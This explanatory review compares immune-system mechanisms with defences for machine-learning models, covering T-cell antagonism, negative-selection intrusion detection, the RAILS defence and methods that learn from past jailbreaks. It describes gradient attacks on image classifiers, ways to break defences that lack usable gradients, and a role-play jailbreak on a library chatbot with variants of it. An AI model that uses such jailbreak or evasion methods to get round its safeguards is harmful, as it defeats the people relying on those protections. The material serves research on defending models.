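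| Antigens present | Output if N = 1, m = 0 (threshold 4) | Output if N = 4, m = 2 (threshold 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with τ = 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The same ten, plus ninety with τ = 3 | 3.7 | 59 |
| The same ten, plus ninety with τ = 1 | 1.9 | 92 |
| The same ten, plus ninety with τ = 0.1 | 1.1 | 99.9 |

When the output is an average, the weakest antigens reduce the response most. T cells that worked like this would hardly ever respond, because very weak self-antigens are everywhere in the body. In experiments, the strongest antagonists are antigens just below the threshold, which fits the model with more proofreading.

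These figures understate how many antagonists it takes. Rademaker and colleagues' fuller formula adds a constant of 3,000 to the denominator, because inhibition is weak when there are few antigens. With that constant, the same ninety antigens with τ = 3 lower the output only from 25 to 22. The paper's curves use 10,000 antagonists.

### The gradient argument

An image classifier computes a score from the brightness of an image's pixels, and the score decides the label. Rademaker and colleagues borrowed an attack called the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to find how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that pushes the score toward a wrong label. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_i, it changes by ε × Σ|w_i|. Each term is tiny, but even a small picture of a handwritten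 digit has 784 pixels, so the terms can add up to a large change in the score.

For a T cell, the counterpart of a pixel is a receptor, described by two numbers: the rate k at which antigens bind to it and the time τ for which they stay. In the simplest version of the model, T = Σkτ ÷ Σk, and the gradient has two parts:

∂T/∂τ_i = k_i ÷ Σk
∂T/∂k_i = (τ_i − T) ÷ Σk

The derivative ∂T/∂τ_i is never negative, so shortening any binding time lowers the output or leaves it unchanged. The derivative ∂T/∂k_i is negative for every antigen that binds for less than the average time, so more binding by those antigens also lowers the output. Most of a T cell's receptors start out empty. The attack therefore fills them with antigens that bind rarely and briefly, which is antagonism by many weak antigens.

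If L receptors are occupied and R are empty, the output falls by a fraction of about

(εR/L) ÷ (1 + εR/L).

If 100 receptors are occupied with a binding time of 1, 30,000 are empty and ε = 0.01, then εR/L is 3 and the output falls by about 75%, although no single input has changed by more than 0.01. Adversarial examples work the same way. Many changes, each too small to matter alone, push the score in one direction.

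### Two regimes

Rademaker and colleagues next simulated an attacker who could adjust the binding times of weak antigens. They kept 3,000 strong antigens fixed and changed 7,000 weak ones step by step along the gradient until the output dropped below the threshold. When m was less than 2, this happened almost at once, and the weak antigens hardly had to change. When m was more than 2, it took 1,000 to 10,000 times as many steps. By then a group of the weak antigens had moved close to the threshold, while the weakest had barely moved.

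This is because an antigen with a very small τ lowers the output by an amount proportional to τ^m, so the slope is proportional to τ^(m−1). Halving τ leaves the slope unchanged if m = 1, halves it if m = 2 and quarters it if m = 3. When m is large, the landscape around the weakest antigens is nearly flat, so an attacker who follows the gradient makes very slow progress there.

The paper calls these the adversarial and ambiguous regimes. Attacks still succeed in the ambiguous regime, but only with inputs that really are near the borderline. Similarly, the strongest antagonists of T cells also activate them weakly. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield had found a similar change in a digit classifier when they made its response to inputs more steeply nonlinear, so both regimes appear in neural networks as well as in cells.

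François had earlier used simulated evolution to design biochemical networks that recognise antigens, and the simplest ones showed severe antagonism. Including self-antigens in the simulation produced better networks, much like adversarial training, where developers train a classifier on attacked examples. These networks triggered inhibition later in the chain, meaning a larger m. Bourassa and colleagues suggest that the main use of extra proofreading steps may be to limit antagonism, because a single step with feedback can separate strong antigens from weak ones when each appears alone.

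### A filter for handwritten digits

Proofreading shrinks weak signals far more than strong ones, and Rademaker and colleagues built a defence for image classifiers on that principle. Before a picture reaches the network, a filter replaces the brightness x of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, with

x^N ÷ (x^N + θ^N).

The filter uses N = 5 and θ = 0.5. If an attack brightens a black background pixel to 0.2, the filter lowers it to about 0.01. If the attack dims a white pixel to 0.8, the filter raises it to 0.91.

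The researchers tested the filter on a very small network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with ε = 0.2 made the network misread 7s as 3s without the filter, but had little effect with it. When they gradually blended a 7 into a 3, the filtered network's score stayed almost flat until about halfway, where a person would also start to see a different digit.

The filter can't stop an attacker who turns a few pixels fully on or off. Rademaker and colleagues added a second layer that averages each pixel with its neighbours, as machine-learning researchers had already proposed. Attacks on a few pixels still changed the network's answer, but the altered digits were often ambiguous to people too. A 0 on its way to becoming a 1 looked like the Greek letter φ, and one image between a 6 and a 9 looked like a 5. This is a better failure because the attacker has to change what the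 picture shows. However, the researchers selected examples that needed about 20 or more pixel changes and set aside as uninformative the cases where one pixel was enough.

This is a neat demonstration on an easy problem. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so a filter can discard the greys without losing much, but a photograph would lose much of its content. It is also unclear how the filter would work on a jailbreak, since words have no faint versions to remove.

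### Shared weaknesses

Antagonism is a weakness that pathogens may exploit. Some researchers have proposed that HIV escapes T cells partly by mutating its antigens into antagonists. Preliminary modelling by Bourassa and colleagues suggests that up to 60% of antigens that differ by one amino acid from a strong foreign or tumour antigen are antagonists. The shared mathematics therefore shows that an attacker can fool T cells and image classifiers in much the same way, but it is not evidence that the immune system is a robust model for engineers to copy.

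Bourassa and colleagues argue that the immune system as a whole may be fairly robust, because otherwise mutated pathogens would fool it constantly. That seems plausible, but the robustness could easily come from parts of the immune system that the equations leave out, such as antibodies, innate defences and the variety of T cells that respond to one infection. The review also suggests that T cells give attackers fewer ways to manipulate them, because they reduce each antigen to little more than its binding time. A classifier that reduced its inputs to a few reliable features might be harder to fool for the same reason, but finding features that an attacker can't imitate would be difficult.

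In 2016 François and colleagues proved that antagonism is unavoidable in any cell that judges antigens by quality regardless of quantity, if all its receptors are alike. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because a network can give each input a different weight.

In newer measurements, antagonism persisted when researchers reduced the number of weak antigens 100-fold, and the most effective antagonists were stronger antigens than before. The original equations could not account for this, so Bourassa and colleagues made the inhibition nonlinear. The simple ratio still explains why antagonism happens, but it doesn't predict its strength well.

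Antagonism can help a pathogen hide, but it can also protect the body. *Engineering TCR-controlled fuzzy logic into CAR T cells enhances therapeutic specificity* (2025) reports experiments on T cells that carried an artificial, tumour-seeking receptor alongside a natural one. Weak antigens acting on the natural receptor suppressed attacks directed by the artificial one, and strong antigens enhanced them. Cells designed to use this effect attacked tumours in mice and did very little harm to healthy tissue.

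### Does the thymus learn from examples?

T-cell selection in the thymus can also be compared to generalisation in machine learning, which is a model's ability to handle data it wasn't trained on. A young T cell meets only some of the body's own peptides, the short protein fragments that serve as its antigens. Negative selection deletes the cells that react to this sample, but it can protect the rest of the body only if this also removes cells that would react to the body's other peptides.

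In *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020) first tried the idea on languages. They created a detector for every possible string of six characters, nearly 400 million in total. A detector reacts to a string if the two match in at least t adjacent positions. For example, "murder" matches "border" in four, so it reacts if t is 3 but not if t is 6. The researchers deleted every detector that reacted to any of 500 strings from *Moby-Dick*, about a page of text. The remaining detectors reacted more to Xhosa, a South African language, than to new English strings.

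This worked only with moderate cross-reactivity. At t = 6, each detector matched a single string, so deleting detectors gave the system no information about other strings. At t = 1, almost every detector reacted to both languages, and selection often deleted all of them.

Peptides were much harder to tell apart. With a realistic level of cross-reactivity, human peptides were less distinct from those of eight pathogens than modern English is from medieval English. Most HIV peptides resembled many human peptides, and none resembled another HIV peptide. After selection on random human peptides, the simulated T cells showed only a slight preference for HIV over unseen human peptides. The preference grew substantially when the researchers chose less redundant training peptides, or simply favoured peptides with rare amino acids. It is not yet known whether the thymus does anything similar, according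 to Wortel's plain-language account for Radboudumc (2020), a Dutch university hospital.

A newer model gives random sampling more credit. Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, a study led from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, estimate that a T cell visits about 240 presenting cells during two days of selection. It encounters between 20,000 and 200,000 of roughly 426,000 self-peptides. They argue that generalisation is possible because two conditions hold:

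- Training resembles testing. Peptides that are common in the thymus tend to be common elsewhere in the body (the correlation is 0.76), and only 0.6% of the body's peptides are missing from the thymus.
- Similar peptides get similar responses. A receptor that fits one self-peptide also fits 44 others on average, against 12 if self-peptides were scattered at random.

In the model, a T cell survives with probability (1 − w)^k, where w is the share of the thymus's peptides it would bind and k is the number of peptides it samples. After 100,000 samples, a cell with w = 1/100,000 has a 37% chance of survival, while a cell with w = 1/10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The survivors therefore mostly react to rare peptides, which limits the harm they can do.

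If each T cell samples 60,000 different peptides, about 14% of the total, selection reduces expected self-reactivity in the body by 91.6% while deleting only 58% of self-reactive receptors. Without cross-reactivity, the protection nearly disappears. The generalisation is in the population that survives selection. An individual T cell either survives or is deleted and learns nothing about peptides it hasn't met, although Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's press release *Does your immune system learn like AI?* (2026) attributes the generalisation to T cells.

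Meyer and colleagues checked the model against existing data. When they removed the genes that AIRE controls from the simulated thymus, the surviving T cells disproportionately targeted the tissues that the immune system attacks in patients with faulty AIRE. The predicted targets included 19 of 21 proteins that an earlier survey had linked to the disease. But the model assumes that T cells sample peptides at random, and its rules for cross-reactivity come from data on only 25 reference peptides.

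The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Meyer and colleagues mainly measure tolerance, which would be perfect if selection deleted every T cell. Wortel and colleagues ask whether the surviving T cells can still distinguish foreign peptides from self-peptides they didn't encounter during selection. Meyer and colleagues do find that selection hardly affects responses to random peptides, but pathogen peptides are a harder test because they closely resemble the body's own. Meyer and colleagues leave the risk of overgeneralising, and so missing pathogens, to future work.

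Shen and colleagues' thymus simulator, which tests software "vaccines" on harmless examples, would depend on the same two conditions. Its examples would have to match what users commonly send, and similar requests would have to get similar responses. Even then, a low false alarm rate would show only that the vaccines tolerate harmless requests, not that they catch attacks. They may miss a jailbreak that closely resembles an ordinary request, just as T cells may miss an HIV peptide that resembles a human one.

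## How well did earlier immune-inspired computer defences work?

Wortel and colleagues deleted every detector that reacted to a page of *Moby-Dick*, using an algorithm originally designed to catch computer viruses. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), when most antivirus programs scanned for signatures, stretches of code that identify known viruses. Such scanning misses viruses that nobody has catalogued yet. Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist, and Alan Perelson, an immunologist, wanted a program that would learn what a computer's own data look like and detect anything else. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls their work the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

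### Negative selection as an algorithm

The program treats the data it protects as "self", the counterpart of the body's own molecules, and makes detectors in much the way that the thymus makes T cells. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with a file of only 32 bits:

1. The program splits the file into strings of equal length, here 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100, 0010, 1001 and 0011.
2. It generates random strings of the same length, such as 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001.
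3. It discards every random string that matches part of the file. That removes 1000 and 1001 and leaves 0111 and 0101 as detectors.
4. From then on, it keeps comparing the file with the detectors. If a virus changes the last string from 0011 to 0111, a detector matches it and the program reports a change.

Long strings almost never match exactly, so the full version counts two strings as a match if they agree in at least r adjacent positions. Wortel and colleagues later adopted this rule.

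Each computer generates its own detectors, so if a virus gets past one set by luck, the next machine's set may still catch it. However, the file must be clean when the program makes the detectors and should rarely change afterwards, and the program doesn't notice deletions.

### The cost of finding detectors

Let P be the probability that two random strings match. For strings of length l in an alphabet of m symbols, Forrest and colleagues use the approximation

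P ≈ m^(−r) × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1].

With 32-bit strings and an 8-bit match, this is (1/256) × (24/2 + 1) = 13/256, or about 0.051. If the detectors are independent, D of them all miss a random change with probability (1 − P)^D. To keep that probability at 10%, the program needs about

D = −ln(0.1) ÷ P = 2.303 ÷ 0.0508 ≈ 45 detectors.

That is a surprisingly small number, and it doesn't depend on the size of the file. But a random candidate becomes a detector only if it matches none of the N normal strings, which happens with probability (1 − P)^N. The program must therefore try about D ÷ (1 − P)^N candidates:

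| Normal strings to avoid | Detectors needed | Random candidates to try |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | about 610 |
| 100 | 45 | about 8,300 |
| 200 | 45 | about 1.5 million |
| 400 | 45 | about 51 billion |

Every extra 100 strings multiplies the work by about 180. The program in the third row makes more than 33,000 candidates for each one it keeps. The thymus also discards most of its candidates. In *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997) report that 95–99% of young T cells die there, so the body makes between 20 and 100 cells for each one it keeps. It can manage this because it makes and tests them in parallel.

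A stricter matching rule keeps the number of tries down. If a match requires 11 adjacent bits instead of 8, P falls to about 0.0056. Protecting 200 strings then takes about 410 detectors, but the program finds them after only about 1,300 tries. Forrest and colleagues show that the search takes the fewest tries when P is about 1/N. However, at that setting the program needs about 2.3 detectors for every normal string, so storing the normal strings themselves would take less room.

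D'haeseleer and colleagues found another reason to doubt that 45 detectors could protect a file of any size. A good set of detectors contains information about the file, since anyone could partly reconstruct the file by checking which strings the detectors don't match. The set must therefore grow with the file. For a million random bits split into 32-bit strings, the set needs at least 3,245 detectors to miss no more than 10% of changes. The formula that gives 45 assumes that detectors are independent, which is not true when so few valid ones exist that they overlap.

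Real programs were much easier to protect than random data. Forrest and colleagues infected a small DOS program of 655 strings with the Timid virus. With a 9-bit match, ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials, and finding them took about 7,300 candidates on average. The formula for random strings gives more than 100 million. Machine code is repetitive, so a program's strings cover much less of the space of possible strings than random ones would.

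The Timid virus was also an easy target, because it adds 300 bytes to the file it infects. When the researchers changed a single instruction in another program, 100 detectors caught the change in 76% of trials. They also saw that an attacker might defeat the method by assembling a virus from segments the program already contains. Their formulas give the chance of catching a random change, not one chosen by an attacker.

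### From files to networks

Steven Hofmeyr and Forrest next used negative selection to look for intruders on a computer network. Their system described each connection between two computers with 49 bits: 8 for the computer inside the network, 32 for the other computer, 1 for which of them was the server and 8 for the type of service. It then used detectors that matched none of the usual connections to check for unusual ones.

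This design also had a memory and a form of restraint. A detector had to match several times before it raised an alarm, and a human operator then had to confirm that something was wrong, much as a T cell needs a second signal. The detector was deleted if the operator did not confirm the alarm, but otherwise it could become a memory detector, which needed fewer matches to raise its next alarm. The combination of memory and restraint that researchers now propose for language models is therefore more than twenty years old, although in this version a person provided most of the restraint.

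Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, set out to build such a system but concluded that nobody should. One of his objections is that 49 bits can record which computers are communicating but not what they send, and many attacks are in the content. An ordinary firewall that keeps logs would be enough for the intrusions that the addresses do reveal. Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley had earlier tried a richer description of each connection, but they found that generating detectors for it at random was completely impractical.

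The amount of normal traffic was also unrealistically small. Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days, but these contained only 3,900 distinct strings. Stibor calculates that 254 computers, each contacting 254 outside servers on 500 kinds of service, would produce about 32 million distinct strings. A random search would then need roughly 10^66,781 candidates to find one detector. This estimate treats connections as random strings, as the 1994 formulas do. Real traffic is far more regular, but the search would still be infeasible even if the estimate were thousands of orders of magnitude too high.

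Related work had more success by giving up the random detectors. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the short sequences of requests a program makes to the operating system when it runs normally, and treated unfamiliar sequences as a sign of trouble. D'haeseleer and colleagues report that these patterns are quite stable for a given program, which makes them a better "self" than the traffic of a whole network. But in 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could disguise an intrusion as a normal sequence.

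### IBM's automated response to viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues at IBM copied a different part of the immune response, in which the body produces a specific remedy and remembers it. When a monitor on a computer detected behaviour typical of a virus, the system ran the suspect program alongside decoy programs meant to be infected. It compared the infected decoys with clean copies to isolate the code that the virus had added. It then chose a short signature from that code and sent it to other computers, which could recognise the virus from then on.

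A badly chosen signature would also match harmless software, so the system estimated how likely each candidate was to appear in legitimate programs and rejected the risky ones. This is also negative selection, but it takes little computation because it screens a few candidates from a real virus instead of millions of random strings.

The system learned from real infections, so someone had to be infected first. It mainly shortened the time between the first infection and protection for everyone else. IBM and the antivirus company Symantec turned it into a commercial product around the end of the 1990s. Automatic analysis followed by rapid distribution of signatures became normal practice in the industry. This worked partly because many viruses of the time copied themselves with little or no change, so one signature could match every copy. One signature is less likely to match every version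 of a jailbreak, which is much easier to reword.

### Holes

Some abnormal strings escape negative selection however many detectors the program makes. Suppose the normal data consist of 1000 and 0001, and a detector matches a string when the two agree on three adjacent bits. To catch the abnormal string 1001, a detector would have to begin with 100 or end with 001. But a detector that begins with 100 also matches 1000, and one that ends with 001 also matches 0001, so the program discards both. The string 0000 is undetectable for the same reason.

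D'haeseleer and colleagues call these strings holes. They arise when two normal strings have the same bits in r − 1 adjacent positions, because the start of one can then be joined to the end of the other, by an attacker or by chance. Computers with the same normal data and matching rule have the same holes, even if each makes its own detectors. D'haeseleer and colleagues suggest that each computer should rearrange the bits in its own way before comparing strings. Similarly, people's MHC molecules differ, so a virus whose fragments aren't displayed in one person may be visible in another.

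Some holes are necessary, because no training sample contains every normal string and a program without holes would raise an alarm at each harmless string it hadn't seen before. The holes should fall on harmless strings rather than on attacks. Stibor tested rearranged bits on two artificial datasets and found that the holes, which had been close to the normal data, became scattered at random. In some cases there were many more of them. The detectors on each machine would then miss attacks that look nothing like normal data and raise alarms at harmless strings that resemble it.

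By then, some researchers had tried a version of negative selection that represented data as points in space instead of strings, and detectors as spheres. Stibor found that this version couldn't compete with standard statistical methods on data with many dimensions. He also complained that researchers usually compared one form of negative selection with another rather than with established alternatives. *Foundations of r-contiguous Matching in Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2009) mentions high false alarm rates and poor scaling among the problems that had appeared in practice.

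### Detectors that nobody has to generate

Stibor also showed how to translate the search for detectors into satisfiability, a well-known logic problem with no known fast general method. He took this as strong evidence, though not proof, that generating every possible detector takes exponential time. Elberfeld and Textor, in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, showed that a program can work without a list of detectors. It only needs to tell whether any of them would match, and a compressed description of the whole set is enough for that. They showed how to construct this description in polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly than in a random search.

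The idea is easiest to see with a simpler kind of detector, which specifies r adjacent symbols at a fixed position and ignores the rest of the string. The complete set of these detectors is every pattern that never occurs at its position in the normal data. Instead of searching randomly for detectors, the program can record the patterns that do occur at each position and flag any string that contains a different one. For 200 normal strings of 32 bits and patterns of 8 bits, there are 25 positions with at most 200 patterns each, so the program stores at most 5,000 entries.

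With the complete set of detectors available, a program can also give a string a score instead of just a yes or no. Textor, in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, uses the number of detectors that match the string as this score. The user can then raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms or lower it to catch more anomalies.

These algorithms made a fair comparison possible. *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) tested negative selection against three established families of methods on 14 datasets from real-world sources. Negative selection performed slightly better on average than any of them, which is good evidence that Stibor's verdict was too harsh about accuracy. The result gives little support to the immune analogy, though, because a program that records normal patterns and flags unfamiliar ones bears little resemblance to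 the thymus, and an engineer could easily have arrived at it without any immunology. The holes also remain, since even a complete set of detectors contains none that match them.

### Danger theory

Negative selection assumes that anything unfamiliar is suspect. On a real network this causes constant false alarms, because people install new software and visit new websites. The immunologist Polly Matzinger had criticised the same assumption in biology. Her danger theory, published in 1994, holds that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage rather than to foreignness as such. That would help explain why the body tolerates food, and fits the fact that dendritic cells display more of the second signal when they detect harm.

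In the 2000s, Uwe Aickelin, Julie Greensmith and colleagues brought the idea into computer security. Their dendritic cell algorithm examines what a program is doing when something goes wrong, whether or not the program is new. Suppose one of the library's computers starts scanning other machines. Many artificial dendritic cells each collect the names of active programs, along with signals from the computer. A burst of failed connections might count as a danger signal and steady traffic as a safe one. When a cell has collected enough signals, it adds up the danger signals, subtracts the safe ones, and labels every program it has collected as dangerous or safe. If 80 of the 100 cells that sampled a program label it dangerous, the program's score is 0.8.

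This is a sensible way to reduce the false alarms, because an unfamiliar program that runs during a quiet period gets a low score. But the designer has to decide in advance which signals indicate danger and how much each should count, and that choice is much of the difficulty of detecting intrusions. The algorithm also gives a higher score to any harmless program that is active when the danger signals are high, although averaging over many cells reduces this error. Each cell compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which is one of the oldest and simplest kinds of classifier. An attacker who works slowly enough to keep the danger signals low may never trigger an alarm.

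### RAILS: breeding examples around an input

All of these systems protected files, computers or networks. A University of Michigan group, funded by a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, instead used ideas from the immune system to protect neural networks from adversarial examples. Its Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System (RAILS) copies the affinity maturation of B cells. Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *RAILS* (2020) and presented it at a workshop as part of a wider framework in *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)* (2021). They tested it against more attacks in a longer journal paper, also titled *RAILS* (2021).

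RAILS builds on an earlier defence called deep k-nearest neighbours, or DkNN. A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns it into a new set of numbers. At each layer, DkNN finds the training pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the new picture. It then chooses the category most common among these neighbours. An attack therefore has to change which neighbours are found as well as the network's final answer. A strong attack can still do this by altering the picture so that most of its neighbours belong to the wrong category.

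Suppose that someone has altered the cover photograph of a detective novel so that the library's classifier files it under cookery. The journal paper describes four steps:

- Sensing. RAILS compares the network's answer with the categories of the nearest training pictures and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.
- Flocking. It finds the nearest training pictures within each category separately, say ten detective covers and ten cookery covers. Both categories start with equal numbers, even if cookery covers would have filled all the places in an ordinary search.
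- Affinity maturation. Within each category, it breeds new pictures. It picks two parents, takes each pixel from one or the other and makes small random changes. The offspring inherit their parents' category and become the parents of the next generation.
- Consensus. The 5% of the final pictures that are closest to the photograph vote on its category. RAILS calls these plasma data, after plasma cells. It also saves the closest 25% as memory data.

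The affinity A between two pictures is the negative of the distance between their numbers at the chosen layer. RAILS picks parent i with probability

exp(A_i/τ) ÷ Σ exp(A_j/τ),

where τ controls how strongly it prefers close pictures. With τ = 1, it picks a picture at distance 1 about 2.7 times as often as one at distance 2. The published rule for mixing pixels seems to contain a slip. It weights each parent by its affinity, but because affinities are negative, the more distant parent would contribute more of the pixels.

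Wang and colleagues state openly that RAILS depends on a hypothesis. Because an attack usually moves a picture only a little, they expect the descendants of detective covers to still get closer to it than the descendants of cookery covers can. If the attack has moved the picture too far for that, breeding will make RAILS more confident of the wrong answer.

RAILS imitates B cells less closely than it appears to. A B cell mutates its own receptor until the receptor fits an antigen, whereas RAILS mutates labelled pictures until they resemble the input. Wang and colleagues support the comparison with an experiment on B cells from mice immunised with a protein. Both the cells and RAILS improved, got worse for a while and then improved again, but did poorly when the researchers switched to a different target. A program produced the biological curves by smoothing five measurements taken over ten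 days. Many search procedures would produce a similar shape, so the resemblance is weak evidence that RAILS works for the same reasons as an immune system.

### What RAILS gained

The first paper tested RAILS on three standard collections of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps along the gradient while it keeps the change to every pixel below a limit. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the limit was 60 for MNIST and 8 for the others. These are the shares of pictures that each method classified correctly:

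| | Plain network | DkNN | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.16% | 97.99% | 97.95% |
| MNIST, attacked | 1.01% | 71.05% | 76.67% |
| SVHN, unaltered | 94.55% | 93.18% | 90.62% |
| SVHN, attacked | 1.66% | 35.70% | 48.26% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 74.98% | 74.00% | 74.00% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 23.28% | 38.26% | 43.00% |

RAILS beat DkNN on attacked pictures by 5.62, 12.56 and 4.74 percentage points, but most of the protection on the two collections of digit pictures came from DkNN, and RAILS still got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report no appreciable loss on unaltered pictures. That's fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but RAILS scored 2.56 points lower than DkNN on SVHN.

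The later papers used a CIFAR-10 network trained to be more robust. RAILS's advantage over DkNN under attack rose to 10.32 points (52.01% against 41.69%), but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was now 4.63 points lower than DkNN's. An operator whose users are mostly honest might well prefer DkNN. If one picture in 100 is an attack, RAILS classifies about 0.1 more attacked pictures correctly per 100 pictures, but gets about 4.5 more wrong overall.

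The evolutionary step may account for less than half of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues switched it off in a separate test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 59.2% to 55.65%. The conditions differed from those of the main comparison, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain comes from the simpler step of starting with equal numbers of pictures from every category. Larger populations didn't help much either. With ten neighbours, accuracy under attack stayed at about 60% when the population increased from 10 to 50 pictures.

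Memory got one small test, in which Wang and colleagues used RAILS to generate 3,000 memory pictures of digits and added them to the training pictures that DkNN uses for comparison, an increase of 5%. On 1,000 newly attacked digits, DkNN's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at 98.5%. The gain amounts to 23 more pictures classified correctly, which could be partly luck. Wang and colleagues also didn't report the effect of adding 3,000 ordinary pictures instead, so even a reliable gain might have come from having more data rather than from remembering attacks.

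### Cost, and an attacker who was missing

RAILS repeats the breeding process for every input, and the work grows in proportion to the population size, the number of generations and the layer size. At the first paper's default settings, with a population of 1,000 and up to 50 generations, RAILS might create 50,000 pictures at each layer to classify one. The journal paper reduces the population to 100 and reports less than 0.1 seconds per picture for 20 generations on a single graphics processor. That is fast enough for many purposes, but these pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels.

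The sensing step should save time by letting ordinary pictures skip the rest of the process, but at a setting that caught 95% of attacks, it also flagged 56% of unaltered pictures. A false alarm only adds computing time, since RAILS still classifies the picture. The main experiments did not include this step.

The journal paper reports eight kinds of attack, and RAILS did better than DkNN against all of them. The same group had designed one of these attacks against nearest-neighbour methods and aimed it at the flocking step. It reduced RAILS's accuracy to 45.5%, compared with 52.01% under the standard attack, although it also took twice as many steps. Targeting one part of the defence therefore probably made the attack more damaging.

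Wang and colleagues describe no attack that targets the evolutionary step. This is a serious gap, because random mutation and selection give an attacker no smooth gradient to follow, so a gradient attack may fail even if the defence is no stronger. Other researchers had broken several defences with this property by substituting a smooth approximation for the part without a usable gradient. Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the evolutionary step to save time, and an attacker could perhaps use the same approximation.

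One of the RAILS results also hints that the standard attacks were poorly suited to finding its weaknesses. AutoAttack combines several attacks and was designed as a tougher test than projected gradient descent. The plain network's accuracy fell from 32.57% under projected gradient descent to 30.26% under AutoAttack, but RAILS's accuracy rose slightly, from 52.01% to 52.84%. That would make sense if AutoAttack was exploiting weaknesses of the network that RAILS doesn't share, while neither test targeted the weaknesses of RAILS itself.

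### What became of these ideas

Negative selection did not become a standard way to protect computers, but it has had other uses. Somayaji lists research on protecting privacy by storing the complement of a database, and a 2019 method for storing passwords in a similar negative form. Textor moved towards immunology and worked with Wortel on using the algorithm, which Forrest and Perelson had based on the thymus, to model the thymus itself.

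RAILS remained a method for small image classifiers in these papers, and Wang and colleagues left continual learning from attacks to future work. The newer proposals for language-model agents are closer to IBM's system than to RAILS. For example, Shen and colleagues' "vaccine" loop follows much the same steps as IBM's system did.

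## Does storing past jailbreaks help a language model recognise new ones?

Storing past jailbreaks helps a great deal when an attacker repeats one, and it can help with altered versions, but there is little evidence that it helps against new kinds of jailbreak. Most experiments don't separate these cases, so their headline figures are hard to compare.

Suppose someone got the library's chatbot to name a novel's murderer by asking it to play a retired detective looking back on the case. A repeat is the same message again, perhaps with the title of a different novel. A variant uses the same trick in another form, such as asking the chatbot to play the butler and write a diary. A new kind of attack uses a trick the defence hasn't been exposed to, such as putting the request in a picture. The immune system has similar problems when an old strain of influenza returns, when a mutated strain arrives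 and when a virus is entirely new to the body. The boundaries aren't sharp, but many of the most impressive results for AI defences come from tests with something close to a repeat.

### Learning from one example

The best evidence on variants comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which makes no comparison with the immune system. Peng and colleagues note that attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a defence that nobody can fool.

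The researchers tested this with six attack strategies and a guard, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which reads each input before it reaches the target model. They gave the defence one or a few successful attacks of each kind, then tested it on attacks that used the same strategies for other harmful requests and on altered versions of the strategies. For example, a defence given requests written in one simple code had to recognise requests written in another.

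In the most successful method, which Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation, a second language model reads the example, summarises its strategy and writes imitations that ask for other harmful things. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy and fine-tuned the guard on the results and an equal number of harmless prompts. After a single example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones. If 600 in 1,000 attacks of each kind had succeeded before, fewer than 3 familiar ones and fewer than 40 altered ones would succeed afterwards.

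The imitations account for much of this improvement. When the researchers trained the guard only on copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on all the imitations. Stored attacks are therefore much more useful if the defence is also trained on likely variants of them.

Simpler methods held up less well when attacks changed. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to match known attacks, similar to the signatures in IBM's antivirus system. With just one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the fine-tuned guard did.

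Fine-tuning also caused few extra false alarms, because Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. But they tested this on the same collection of user questions they had drawn the harmless training prompts from, and they acknowledge that this probably made the guard look better.

Peng and colleagues' method also needs someone to notice a successful jailbreak, and by then the attacker already has a harmful answer. They consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where one answer could do great harm. They leave open how effective it would be against attackers who know how it works.

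### Retraining the model during use

Unlike Peng and colleagues, who retrain a separate guard, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrain the model itself in *Test-Time Immunization*. They do this while people are using the model, training it on attacks that have just succeeded. They reason that recognising a harmful answer is easier than anticipating every prompt that might produce one.

When the model finishes an answer, the system adds a "gist token", an artificial word that the researchers have trained to summarise whether the answer is harmful. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity at that token and decides whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The check takes very little time because the model has already processed the rest of the text. It raised the average time per request from 7.18 to 7.21 seconds, compared with 36.13 seconds for a method that uses a second model for the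 check.

Suppose that the retired-detective trick works and the detector notices. The system then saves the exchange in two memories:

- The jailbreak memory stores the prompt with a refusal in place of the answer. The model trains on this pair, mixed with ordinary questions and answers so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
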